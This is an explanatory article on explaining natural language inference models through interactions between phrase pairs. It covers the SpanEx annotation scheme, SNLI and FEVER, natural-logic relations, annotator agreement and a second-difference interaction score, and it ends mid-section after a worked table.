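# Explaining natural language inference models by the interactions between phrases in premise and hypothesis

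## What is a natural language inference model, and why explain it with pairs of phrases?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The answer is one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, contradiction if the two cannot both be true, and neutral otherwise. For example, if the premise is "Two women are running", the hypothesis "Two men are walking" gets the label contradiction, and "Two people are running" gets entailment. "Two women are running for a bus" is neutral because the premise gives no information about a bus.

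The label depends on how parts of the two sentences relate, so one way to explain a model's answer is to pair those parts, such as "two women" with "two men" and "are running" with "are walking". Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023) built SpanEx, the main dataset for this kind of explanation, in *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*. Annotators marked pairs of phrases in 7,071 examples and labelled each pair with a relation such as synonym or antonym. The researchers then examined whether six language models depend on the same pairs.

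### The task and its two datasets

*Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025) traces the task to "textual entailment", which Dagan and Glickman proposed in 2004, and to a series of public challenges from 2005 to 2011. The three-label version dates from 2008.

Entailment in NLI is usually looser than entailment in logic. In logic, "Tom is tall and thin" entails "Tom is tall" because of its form, whatever the two adjectives mean. But "Two women are running" entails "Two people are running" only because of what "women" and "people" mean. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls this semantic entailment, and says a text entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible world in which the text is true. NLI therefore depends heavily on relations between word meanings, which SpanEx records.

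The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) provided enough examples to train neural networks on the task. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) showed photo captions, without the photos, to about 2,500 crowd workers. Each caption served as a premise, for which a worker wrote three hypotheses: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as a true hypothesis, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as a possible one and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a false one. The corpus contains 570,152 pairs, with premises of 14 tokens on average and hypotheses of about 8.

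The running example is a contradiction only if both sentences describe the same scene, since two women can run in one place while two men walk in another. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The two contradict each other if they describe the same boat, and are neutral if they describe different boats. Asking workers to caption a single photo, even though they never saw it, largely removed this ambiguity.

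Annotators still disagreed on some pairs. Four more people labelled each pair in a tenth of the corpus. At least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of cases, and all five agreed in 58%. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. The lower agreement on neutral may be partly because the label covers different kinds of pairs. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) lists pairs on unrelated subjects, pairs in which the hypothesis adds detail to the premise, and pairs in which the obstacle is pragmatic. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) cites earlier work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which disagreement persisted even as the number of annotators grew.

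SpanEx also draws on *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a fact-checking dataset. Annotators extracted claims from Wikipedia sentences and then altered them by paraphrasing, negating, substituting one thing for another, or making the claim more general or more specific. Other annotators, who did not know the source sentence, looked for evidence in Wikipedia and marked each of the 185,445 claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The sentence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island", for example, refutes the claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai".

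The FEVER labels map onto the NLI labels if the evidence is treated as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. "Supported" becomes entailment, "refuted" becomes contradiction, and "not enough information" becomes neutral. The match is imperfect because claims labelled "not enough information" come with no evidence sentences, so Ray Choudhury and colleagues used a retrieval system to find sentences close to those claims. They also dropped the 16.8% of examples with more than one evidence sentence. The standards for contradiction differ too. Thorne and colleagues told annotators to err on the side of caution. For example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships. A reader used to SNLI's photo captions might well call that pair a contradiction.

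NLI was once a standard test of language understanding, but *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3's was the only major large language model release to report an NLI score. Smaller models trained for NLI are still used as components of other systems. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes a system for checking scientific claims that pairs each claim with five retrieved sentences and uses an NLI model to label each pair. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a 435-million-parameter NLI model to catch unsupported statements in a larger model's output. Models trained for NLI are also accurate. In *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026), the fine-tuned model RoBERTa-large scored 93.1% on SNLI, while GPT-4o-mini scored 87.9% without task-specific training.

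### How an encoder reads two sentences at once

The six models in the SpanEx study belong to the family of BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced at Google. BERT is an encoder, a neural network that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers). It first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. The premise and the hypothesis go into a single sequence, with a special classification token, CLS, at the front and a separator token between them. Each token's initial vector is the sum of three learned vectors, which represent the token itself, its position and the sentence it belongs to.

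The sequence then passes through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller version of BERT. Each layer updates every token's vector with information from the other tokens' vectors, and numerical weights determine how much comes from each. Each attention head computes one set of weights, and the smaller BERT has 12 heads per layer. When a layer updates the vector for "women", one head may draw mostly on "running" and another mostly on "men". Earlier models commonly encoded the two sentences separately before comparing them. BERT processes both in one sequence, so tokens in each sentence can draw on tokens in the other from the first layer.

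After the last layer, the vector at the CLS position stands for the whole pair. A linear classifier turns this vector, **c**, into one score per label. The score for label *k* is

*s*ₖ = *w*ₖ,₁*c*₁ + *w*ₖ,₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₖ,₇₆₈*c*₇₆₈,

where the *w*'s are learned weights and 768 is the length of the vector. A softmax function converts the three scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The classifier's weights, 3 × 768 = 2,304 in all, are the only new ones that NLI requires. Everything else comes from pre-training, in which BERT learned to fill in hidden words and to tell whether one passage followed another. Fine-tuning on labelled sentence pairs then adjusts all the weights together.

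The model has to make any comparison between "women" and "men" in the layers below the classifier. The classifier receives the result mixed with everything else in 768 numbers. It outputs a label and a probability, which don't show which words the model compared.

### Why the right label is not enough

A model can also reach the right label without comparing the sentences. *Reading Why* (2026) reports that a simple word-counting classifier reached 64.8% accuracy on SNLI from the hypothesis alone, compared with about 33% for guessing. The people who wrote the hypotheses left cues to the label, such as negation words, which are a well-known sign of contradiction.

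Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, looked at the problem from another side by deleting whole classes of words. They measured the share of above-chance performance that survives,

*R* = 100 × (accuracy after deletion − chance) / (original accuracy − chance).

On MNLI, a successor to SNLI with more varied text, a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base scored 87.8%. When every noun was removed, it kept 72% of its above-chance performance, an accuracy between 72% and 73%. Large language models that answered directly kept between 36% and 70%. On ANLI, whose writers set out to fool strong models, a larger RoBERTa kept only 24%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the difference to shortcuts in the MNLI data, since they found no link between robustness and signs that a model had already seen the test items.

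Without the nouns, the example reads "Two are running" and "Two are walking", and a model could still answer "contradiction" from the verbs. It could also answer correctly by relying on some habit of the people who wrote the false captions. The label would be the same, so only an explanation of the prediction could show how the model reached it.

### From highlighted words to pairs of phrases

The most common explanation of a text model is a heat map, which scores each word by its contribution to the prediction. For the running example, a good heat map would highlight "women", "running", "men" and "walking". These are the right words, but their individual scores don't show that "women" counts towards a contradiction only because the hypothesis has "men" in its place. If the hypothesis also had "women", the same word in the premise would be a match.

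A little arithmetic shows that fixed word scores cannot express this. Let both sentences end in "are running", and let the subject of each be either "women" or "men". The score for contradiction should be high when the subjects differ and low when they are the same. Suppose it is the sum of a number *a* for the premise's word and a number *b* for the hypothesis's word. The two matching cases then add up to

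[*a*(women) + *b*(women)] + [*a*(men) + *b*(men)],

and the two contradictory cases add up to

[*a*(women) + *b*(men)] + [*a*(men) + *b*(women)].

These totals are equal, so the contradictory cases cannot both score higher than the matching ones. The totals leave out any interaction, which is a joint effect of the two words beyond the sum of their separate effects.

SNLI results are consistent with this. The word-counting classifier in *Reading Why* gives each word its own weight, and its accuracy rose only from 64.8% to 65.7% when it received the premise as well as the hypothesis. An early classifier by Bowman and colleagues, which had features for pairs of words across the two sentences, reached 78.2%. It also had other features, including a measure of word overlap, so its higher accuracy cannot be attributed to the pairs alone.

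A heat map describes one prediction at a time, and even an accurate one leaves the reader to work out which phrases in the premise pair with which phrases in the hypothesis. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) write that heat maps assume linearity, meaning that some parts of the input matter more than others and each part contributes independently of the rest. Independence is hard to defend for a task that consists of comparing two sentences.

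Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, set three kinds of explanation side by side. They differ in what receives a score:

| Explanation | What receives a score | Example | Candidates in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a single token | "women" | 8 |
| Token-pair | one token from each sentence | "women" and "men" | 16 |
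| Span-pair | one unbroken stretch of words from each sentence | "two women" and "two men" | 100 |

The last column counts each word as one token. A four-word sentence contains ten spans, which are unbroken stretches of words from a single word up to the whole sentence, so a premise and hypothesis of four words each have 10 × 10 span pairs. In SNLI, the average premise has 14 tokens and the average hypothesis has 8. Two sentences of these lengths have 22 tokens, 112 token pairs and 3,780 span pairs, so testing every span pair separately soon takes a lot of computation.

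The argument for pairing spans rather than tokens is that people think in phrases. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives the example of a FEVER claim that places the Rodney King riots in "the most populous county in the USA". A token explanation might select "Rodney", "California" and "USA". A token-pair explanation might link "USA" to "California", which connects the claim to the evidence but is hardly a reason. A span-pair explanation might link "the most populous county in the USA" to "Los Angeles County", which lets a reader see why the evidence supports the claim.

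### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. In the running example, "The model answered 'contradiction' because women are not men" is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the model relied on the verbs or on the hypothesis alone. Jacovi and Goldberg consider explanations that are plausible but unfaithful potentially the worst kind, and give the example of a judge who relies on a convincing but false account of why a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

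They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at explanations, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need one. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, because the nicer-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but they would learn nothing about how the model works. Sun therefore treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people reach a goal, as a third property.

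SpanEx's annotators knew the correct label and marked the phrase pairs that justified it, so their annotations are evidence of how people reason about the sentences. They don't show whether a model uses the same pairs. Testing that requires intervening on the model's input, for instance by removing the marked words and measuring how much the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation of a complex model to be perfectly faithful, and recommend asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

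### Two meanings of "hierarchical"

Research on interactions uses the word "hierarchical" in two unrelated ways. The older use refers to scores for words, phrases and whole sentences, arranged in a tree. *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) builds the tree upwards from single words, adding one adjacent word at a time. In "not very good", the phrase "very good" scores strongly positive, and adding "not" makes the score of the whole phrase negative. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) works downwards, splitting the text wherever the interaction between neighbouring parts is weakest. For a negative film review that reads "a waste of good performance", the most important phrase it identifies is "waste of good", in which "waste" overrides "good". Such a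 tree is informative because a phrase's score need not equal the sum of its words' scores, as *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019) stresses.

These methods suit a single text. Ray Choudhury and colleagues object that such hierarchies restrict interactions to neighbouring spans, whereas the phrases that decide an NLI label are in different sentences. If the two sentences in our example are joined end to end, "are running two" separates "women" from "men". A tree that joins neighbouring spans can combine the two words only within a longer span such as "women are running two men", which is not a phrase.

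In SpanEx, by contrast, the hierarchy has two levels of annotation. A high-level span is the longest stretch of words, short of the whole sentence, that has a meaning of its own and stands in one of the relations to a span in the other sentence. A low-level span is the shortest stretch that meets the same conditions. For example, "two women" and "two men" are high-level antonyms that contain the low-level antonyms "women" and "men", and "are running" and "are walking" likewise contain "running" and "walking". Neither level carries a score. The levels differ in how much text the relation covers. The high-level pair includes "two", although that word is the same in both sentences and does not contribute to the opposition.

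## How do annotators sort phrase pairs into synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms and danglers?

SpanEx has three relations for pairs of spans. Synonyms, such as "two young children" and "two kids", mean the same thing. Antonyms, such as "one tan girl" and "a boy", are opposites. In a hypernym pair, one span is more general than the other, as "animal" is more general than "mammal". A dangler is a span with no partner in the other sentence.

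Hypernym pairs have a direction. "All workers joined for a French dinner" entails "All workers joined for a dinner", because every French dinner is a dinner. The more general phrase is in the hypothesis, so this is a hypothesis-side hypernym (Hypernym-P2-P1 in SpanEx). Swapping the sentences makes the pair a premise-side hypernym (Hypernym-P1-P2) and changes the label to neutral, since the dinner could have been Italian.

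### Seven relations from natural logic

Ray Choudhury and colleagues relate these categories to natural logic, which draws inferences from ordinary sentences without first translating them into a formal language. Full translation rarely works on everyday text. MacCartney and Manning (2009), in *An extended model of natural logic*, cite a system that used full translation and found a proof for fewer than 4% of the problems in an early entailment challenge.

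Their own model compares the sets of things that words describe. Let *x* be the set for a phrase in the premise and *y* the set for a phrase in the hypothesis. Everything in the universe *U* is in both sets, in *x* only, in *y* only or in neither. Each of these four regions can be empty or not, which gives 2⁴ = 16 cases. In nine of the cases, *x* or *y* contains nothing at all or everything there is. MacCartney and Manning set those nine aside because few everyday expressions have such meanings. The other seven are their basic relations:

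| Natural logic relation | Definition | Example (*x*, *y*) | SpanEx counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | *x* = *y* | couch, sofa | Synonym |
| Forward entailment | *x* ⊂ *y* | crow, bird | Hypothesis-side hypernym |
| Reverse entailment | *x* ⊃ *y* | European, French | Premise-side hypernym |
| Negation | *x* ∩ *y* = ∅ and *x* ∪ *y* = *U* | human, nonhuman | Antonym |
| Alternation | *x* ∩ *y* = ∅ and *x* ∪ *y* ≠ *U* | cat, dog | Antonym |
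| Cover | *x* ∩ *y* ≠ ∅ and *x* ∪ *y* = *U* | animal, nonhuman | None |
| Independence | All other cases | hungry, hippo | Dangler in the hypothesis |

Negation and alternation both mean that nothing belongs to the two sets at once. Under negation, everything belongs to one set or the other, while under alternation some things belong to neither. Most pairs that people call antonyms are alternations, such as "hot" and "cold", since water can also be lukewarm. "Women" and "men" in the running example are an alternation too, because a bus is neither. Cover has no counterpart in SpanEx and is rare outside negated phrases such as "not French" and "not German", where everything is at least one of the two.

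The same definitions work for whole sentences if the sets contain possible situations instead of things. MacCartney and Manning can then group the relations into the three NLI labels. Equivalence and forward entailment count as entailment, negation and alternation as contradiction, and the other three relations as neutral. SpanEx applies nearly the same grouping to phrases, although the relation between two phrases may differ from the relation between the sentences that contain them.

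### The chunk labels of SemEval

*SemEval-2016 Task 2* (Agirre, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues, 2016) has a similar set of labels. It is part of SemEval, a series of workshops where research groups test their systems on shared tasks. In this task, systems explain how similar two sentences are by pairing their chunks, which are short units such as "the bald man" or "on his chair". Ray Choudhury and colleagues do not cite this work, but five of its seven main labels have close counterparts in SpanEx. The definitions and examples below come from SemEval's guidelines for a 2015 pilot, and the last column treats sentence 1 as the premise.

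| Label | Meaning | Example (sentence 1, sentence 2) | SpanEx counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQUI | Same meaning in this context | "abduct", "kidnapped" | Synonym |
| OPPO | Incompatible opposites | "soar", "slump" | Antonym |
| SPE1 | Chunk in sentence 1 is more specific | "in bus accident", "in road accident" | Hypothesis-side hypernym |
| SPE2 | Chunk in sentence 2 is more specific | "in Pakistan", "in NW Pakistan" | Premise-side hypernym |
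| SIMI | Similar, but none of the above | "12", "10" | None |
| REL | Related in some other way | "through the streets", "with traffic" | None |
| NOALI | No corresponding chunk | "in Kenya" (sentence 2 only) | Dangler |

Annotators also scored each pair of chunks for similarity, up to 5 for equivalent chunks. In the pilot, a chunk could have only one partner, so the guidelines included an eighth label, ALIC, for a chunk whose natural partner was already paired with another chunk. SemEval's *Task 2* removed that limit in 2016, and SpanEx doesn't have it either. *Why do you say they are similar?* (2016) describes a system that learned from typed pairs like these to give them as the reasons for a similarity judgement.

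SemEval's annotators divided each sentence into chunks before they read the other one. In SpanEx, the boundaries of a span depend on both sentences, because each span has to be related to something in the other sentence. SpanEx also has no equivalent of SIMI or REL, so an annotator who sees two phrases whose meanings overlap, with neither meaning including the other, has to choose a relation that doesn't quite fit or leave the pair unmarked.

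Annotators disagreed about the FEVER claim that Benjamin Walker is a stand-up comedian, for which the evidence calls him an American actor. In the SpanEx annotations on Hugging Face, one annotator marked "actor" as the more general term, another marked "comedian" as the more general term, and the third did not mark the pair. Some actors are comedians, but neither group includes the other, so natural logic would class the two words as independent, and SIMI would probably fit them best.

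### The annotation procedure

The dataset contains 3,865 examples from SNLI and 3,206 from FEVER. Three professional annotators worked on each example. All were university-educated and fluent in English, and one was a native speaker. They trained on 200 examples each from SNLI and FEVER, with two rounds of feedback, before starting the main batch.

Annotators saw the premise, the hypothesis and the correct label, and worked in two passes. In the first pass, they paired high-level spans. The annotation tool suggested span boundaries from a parse tree, which divides a sentence into grammatical phrases, but annotators could ignore the suggestions. In the second pass, they looked inside each high-level pair for shorter spans that were still related. They skipped articles and any detail that appeared in only one sentence.

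A program then added exact word matches between the two sentences as synonyms, except those made up only of stopwords (very common words such as "the"), and marked the remaining unpaired spans as danglers. The paper is inconsistent about exact matches at the high level. According to its main text, annotators were to leave all exact matches to the program, but under the guidelines in its appendix, they were to mark high-level matches by hand. The released data fit the guidelines better, since they list all three annotators as having matched names such as "Natasha Lyonne" across the two sentences.

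Annotators followed some extra rules for FEVER, where each piece of evidence starts with the title of its Wikipedia page. They linked the claim to the title as well as to the sentence, and they linked pronouns to names. If the claim is "Sabbir Khan directed a movie", for example, "he" in the evidence can count as a synonym of "Sabbir Khan". "Synonym" in SpanEx therefore includes phrases that refer to the same person or thing in context, even if they are not dictionary synonyms.

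### Two examples in full

The table below applies the procedure to the running example and to a neutral one, "Two women are running" with "Two women are running for a bus". Ray Choudhury and colleagues give the four antonym pairs. The other rows follow from their guidelines, assuming that "two" is not on the program's list of stopwords.

| Example | Level | Premise | Hypothesis | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
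| Contradiction | High | two women | two men | Antonym |
| | High | are running | are walking | Antonym |
| | Low | women | men | Antonym |
| | Low | running | walking | Antonym |
| | Low | two | two | Synonym (automatic) |
| Neutral | High | two women | two women | Synonym |
| | High | are running | are running for a bus | Premise-side hypernym |
| | Low | two | two | Synonym (automatic) |
| | Low | women | women | Synonym (automatic) |
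| | Low | running | running | Synonym (automatic) |
| | Low | – | for a bus | Dangler (automatic) |

The hypernym in the neutral example resembles one in the guidelines, where "wash their hands" is a hypernym of "wash their hands in a sink". An annotator could instead pair "are running" with the identical words in the hypothesis as synonyms and leave "for a bus" as a high-level dangler. Both versions would justify the neutral label, but the guidelines favour the longer span.

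Natural logic does not separate the two versions. Adding a phrase normally makes a description more specific, so MacCartney and Manning classify "sing" and "sing off-key" as reverse entailment, which corresponds to a hypernym in the premise. Ray Choudhury and colleagues compare danglers to independence. That comparison is loose, because independence is a relation between two expressions and a dangler is a single expression. Reverse entailment is a better description when the dangler adds detail to something in the premise.

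Two annotators made this choice differently for one example in the released data. The evidence gives Ted Cruz's date of birth as December 22, 1970, and the claim is that he "was conceived on" that date. One annotator paired the two dates as synonyms and left "was conceived on" unpaired. Another marked the whole phrase about the birth as a hypernym of the phrase about the conception, and "born" as a hypernym of "conceived". Neither word is more general than the other, but FEVER labels the example neutral, and a hypernym in the premise is one of the two ways to justify that label.

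### Which relations go with which label

SpanEx sets rules for which relations each label requires or allows. In an entailment example, every part of the hypothesis should have a synonym or a more specific counterpart in the premise, and only the premise may have danglers. A neutral example needs at least one premise-side hypernym or one dangler in the hypothesis. A contradiction needs at least one antonym. Annotators could use synonyms and hypothesis-side hypernyms under any label, but antonyms only under contradiction. When an example broke these rules, the team returned it for correction.

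The counts for SNLI are as follows, with entailment (E), neutral (N) and contradiction (C) in separate columns:

| Relation | High E | High N | High C | Low E | Low N | Low C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym, by annotators | 3,964 | 2,490 | 1,954 | 1,537 | 735 | 447 |
| Synonym, automatic | 404 | 1,004 | 458 | 7,807 | 5,773 | 4,292 |
| Hypothesis-side hypernym | 3,887 | 1,392 | 1,072 | 1,770 | 446 | 417 |
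| Premise-side hypernym | 0 | 2,526 | 185 | 0 | 1,529 | 65 |
| Antonym | 0 | 0 | 4,407 | 0 | 0 | 3,941 |
| Hypothesis dangler | 81 | 1,903 | 558 | 1,913 | 2,375 | 2,937 |
| Premise dangler | 3,234 | 3,733 | 3,184 | 4,186 | 2,705 | 4,511 |

The counts appear to include each annotator's marks separately. For instance, the 4,407 high-level antonyms correspond to 3,004 distinct pairs of spans. Elsewhere the paper gives 4,186 as the total for low-level premise danglers, but that is the count for entailment alone. The counts for all three labels add up to 11,402.

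The zeros follow from the rules, so they are not evidence about language. The other numbers are more informative because annotators had a choice. They could mark premise-side hypernyms in both contradictions and neutral examples, yet 93% of the high-level ones are in neutral examples. Hypothesis-side hypernyms are less concentrated in one label, with 61% of the high-level ones in entailment examples. These figures may still partly reflect the annotators' knowledge of the label, since someone looking for the reason for a contradiction may not mark a hypernym elsewhere in the sentence.

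At the high level, 75% of danglers in the hypothesis are in neutral examples, as expected under the scheme. At the low level, only 33% are, and contradictions have more of them than neutral examples do. A likely reason is that annotators skipped articles and extra details at this level, which left many scraps of text for the program to mark as danglers. A low-level dangler is therefore a weak sign of unsupported information.

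In FEVER, claims and evidence often share names, and synonyms are the most common relation. Annotators marked 19,785 at the high level, and the program added 9,939. There are only 572 premise-side hypernyms at the high level and 127 at the low level. Danglers are the main justification for the neutral label in FEVER, and 4,082 of the 4,211 high-level claim danglers are in neutral examples. In a typical example, the claim is "Elizabeth Olsen was born in Nebraska" and the evidence lists Olsen's films. The annotators paired only Olsen's name and "she" in the evidence with anything in the claim.

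Low-level spans are nearly always single words, averaging between 1.06 and 1.42 tokens for the relations that annotators marked. High-level spans average from 2.49 tokens for synonyms in FEVER to 6.48 for antonyms in FEVER. The reported lengths of danglers are harder to believe. High-level danglers in SNLI hypotheses have a reported average of 9.48 tokens, although a whole SNLI hypothesis averages about 8. Those in FEVER claims have a reported average of 19.20 tokens, which is far longer than most claims.

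### How far the annotators agreed

Annotators can agree on which pairs of spans to mark and on which relation to give each pair. Ray Choudhury and colleagues counted matching pairs in two ways. An exact match requires identical spans. A relaxed match requires only that the two premise spans share a token and that the two hypothesis spans do too.

For example, the claim "Mount Hood is in Hawaii" is paired with evidence that mentions Oregon's highest mountain. All three annotators marked "Oregon" and "Hawaii" as low-level antonyms. At the high level, each paired "is in Hawaii" with a different span: "In addition to being Oregon", "to being Oregon's highest mountain", and the two combined. Exact matching counts these as three pairs with one annotator each, while relaxed matching counts them as one pair with three annotators. High-level spans are not always phrases with a meaning of their own,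 since "In addition to being Oregon" stops before its noun.

The next table gives the share of pairs that all three annotators marked and the Fleiss' kappa for the relations they assigned to those pairs.

| Dataset and level | All three, exact | Kappa, exact | All three, relaxed | Kappa, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, high | 24% | 0.85 | 65% | 0.72 |
| SNLI, low | 11% | 0.86 | 20% | 0.69 |
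| FEVER, high | 33% | 0.71 | 68% | 0.75 |
| FEVER, low | 15% | 0.92 | 33% | 0.88 |

Annotators agreed well on the relation when they chose the same spans, but they often chose different ones. At the high level, much of the disagreement was about where spans begin and end. Relaxed matching more than doubles the share of matching spans there, but helps less at the low level. Ray Choudhury and colleagues suggest that low-level annotations are complementary, meaning that different people notice different reasons for the same label. Relaxed matching may overstate agreement at the high level, since two long spans can share a word without expressing the same idea.

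The kappa values are higher than they would be if the annotators had not seen the label. If all three had marked every pair in a contradiction as an antonym and every other pair as a synonym, without reading the sentences, their kappa would have been 1. They had more options than that, but the label still ruled out some relations for all three. Kappa also covers only the pairs that all three marked, which are probably the easier ones.

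Agreement varied between the relations. In SNLI, all three annotators marked exactly the same spans for 38% of high-level synonyms, 26% of hypothesis-side hypernyms, 14% of antonyms and 9% of premise-side hypernyms. In FEVER, they did so for only 5 of 511 high-level premise-side hypernyms. Span length doesn't fully explain the differences, because antonyms and premise-side hypernyms in SNLI are almost equally long. Annotators agreed least on premise-side hypernyms, which are supposed to explain many neutral examples. Neutral also had the lowest agreement of any label when Bowman and colleagues built SNLI.

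### How the label shapes the relation

SpanEx uses "antonym" much more broadly than the ordinary sense of the word. The category includes true opposites such as "dead" and "alive", but also "girl" and "boy", "Bombay" and "New Delhi", "1979" and "1995", and "sitcom" and "river". Most of these pairs fit alternation in natural logic, since nothing can be both a sitcom and a river, and two names form an alternation whenever they refer to different things. The SpanEx guidelines also list "parent" and "child" as antonyms, although every parent is also somebody's child. SemEval instead gave different numbers the label SIMI, as with "12" and "10" in the headlines about Pakistan.

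Some pairs seem to have been marked as antonyms only because the rules required every contradiction to contain at least one. For example, FEVER classes the claim that the television series *Agent Raghav* "bought Best Weekend Show" as refuted by evidence that the series was nominated for that award. All three annotators marked "nominated" and "bought" as antonyms. The two words are not mutually exclusive, but they were the obvious pair to mark.

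The opposite happens in neutral examples. In one, the evidence is that Joseph Goebbels' ministry takes control of news and the arts in Germany, and the claim has "Russia" in place of "Germany". FEVER's label is neutral. "Germany" and "Russia" exclude each other just as "Bombay" and "New Delhi" do, but no annotator paired them. An antonym would have broken the rules, so "Russia" became a dangler. Similarly, one claim is that Rick Ross founded Epitaph Records, while the evidence is that he founded Maybach Music Group. The annotators marked no relation between the two company names.

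A reasonable explanation for treating these pairs differently is that an organisation is founded in only one place, so "Bombay" rules out "New Delhi", whereas a person can found two record labels. MacCartney and Manning make the same distinction with verbs. Being married to a German excludes being married to an Italian, but eating cats and eating dogs are independent. They first record the relation between the words, then work out how the surrounding sentence affects it. SpanEx uses a single label for both steps. An antonym in SpanEx is therefore a pair of phrases that annotators, who already knew the two sentences contradicted each other, judged to be responsible for the contradiction.

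The running example also depends on context in this way. "Someone was early" and "Someone was late" are independent under MacCartney and Manning's rules because they can be about different people. Similarly, the antonyms "women" and "men" produce a contradiction only under SNLI's assumption that both sentences describe the same scene.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues gave annotators the label so that the relations would be consistent with it. This makes sense if the goal is to record how people justify an answer. As a result, researchers cannot use the annotations to test whether antonyms cause contradictions, although they can still use them to test models.

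### Negation reverses the hypernym rule

The rules for hypernyms fail when a negative word comes before the phrases. "No one ate dinner" entails "No one ate a French dinner". The hypothesis has the more specific phrase, so "dinner" is a premise-side hypernym of "a French dinner". In SpanEx that relation indicates neutral, and annotators could not use it under entailment. The rule also fails if the sentences are swapped. "No one ate a French dinner" does not entail "No one ate dinner", since people may have eaten an Italian one, but the pair is now a hypothesis-side hypernym, which indicates entailment.

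MacCartney and Manning handle such cases by tracking how each word affects the relations inside it. Most contexts are upward monotone, meaning that they pass forward and reverse entailment on unchanged. "Not", "no", "nobody" and "without" are downward monotone and swap the two. For the dinner example, the calculation has three steps:

1. Inserting "French" makes the phrase more specific, so "dinner" and "French dinner" stand in reverse entailment.
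2. "No one" swaps reverse entailment for forward entailment.
3. Forward entailment between the sentences means that the label is entailment.

Two downward monotone words cancel each other out. "Pants" is more specific than "clothes". "Without" reverses this relation and "nobody" reverses it again, so "Nobody can enter without pants" entails "Nobody can enter without clothes".

This can happen without a negative word. "All" and "every" are downward monotone for the noun that follows them and upward monotone for the rest of the sentence. So the rule works for "French dinner" in "All workers joined for a French dinner", but it fails for "workers", because "All workers joined for a dinner" entails "All French workers joined for a dinner". "Most" is harder still, because neither "Most humans talk" nor "Most animals talk" entails the other, even though every human is an animal.

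Longer spans solve part of the problem. If Tom did not see an animal, then he did not see a dog, so an annotator can pair "did not see an animal" with "did not see a dog". This is a legitimate hypothesis-side hypernym, since everyone who saw no animal also saw no dog. But the low-level pair inside it, "animal" and "dog", runs in the opposite direction and breaks the rule for entailment. For "No one ate dinner", even a longer span doesn't work, because it would have to include "no one" and would then be the whole sentence, which the definition of a high-level span excludes.

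Negation causes less trouble in contradictions, because annotators could count the negated phrase as an antonym. For example, they paired "worked as an Inspector of Finances" with "refused to work as an Inspector of Finances". Low-level pairs can make little sense outside the two sentences they come from. For the claim that Padua "has no economy or communications", two annotators marked "hub" and "no" as antonyms.

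The zero counts for premise-side hypernyms under entailment don't show how often the reversal occurs in SNLI or FEVER, since the team would have sent such annotations back. The reversal is probably rare in SNLI, because captions mostly describe what is in a photo. To handle it fully, MacCartney and Manning's program, NatLog, needs a list of edits that turn the premise into the hypothesis, a relation for each edit, and a grammatical analysis to find which words each negation affects. NatLog answered all but one of the quantifier problems correctly on FraCaS, a test suite of textbook-style inferences, and 70% of the single-premise problems overall. On the longer and more natural texts of a later entailment challenge, which often require paraphrase or reasoning about time, its accuracy was 59% with two labels to choose from.

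## How are interactions between words scored and built up into phrases?

Suppose a model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.95 for the running example, and the probability falls to 0.40 when "women" and "men" are both missing. The drop of 0.55 shows that the two words matter, but each might account for part of it separately. To find out whether they interact, researchers also run the model with only one of the two words missing.

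### The second difference

The interaction between words *a* and *b* is

*I*(*a*, *b*) = *f*(both) − *f*(without *a*) − *f*(without *b*) + *f*(without both),

where *f* is the model's output, such as the probability of the predicted label. This is a second difference, meaning a difference between two differences. The invented numbers below give three different interactions for the same joint drop of 0.55, with "women" as *a* and "men" as *b*:

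| Case | Both | Without *a* | Without *b* | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Additive | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Redundant | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.45 |

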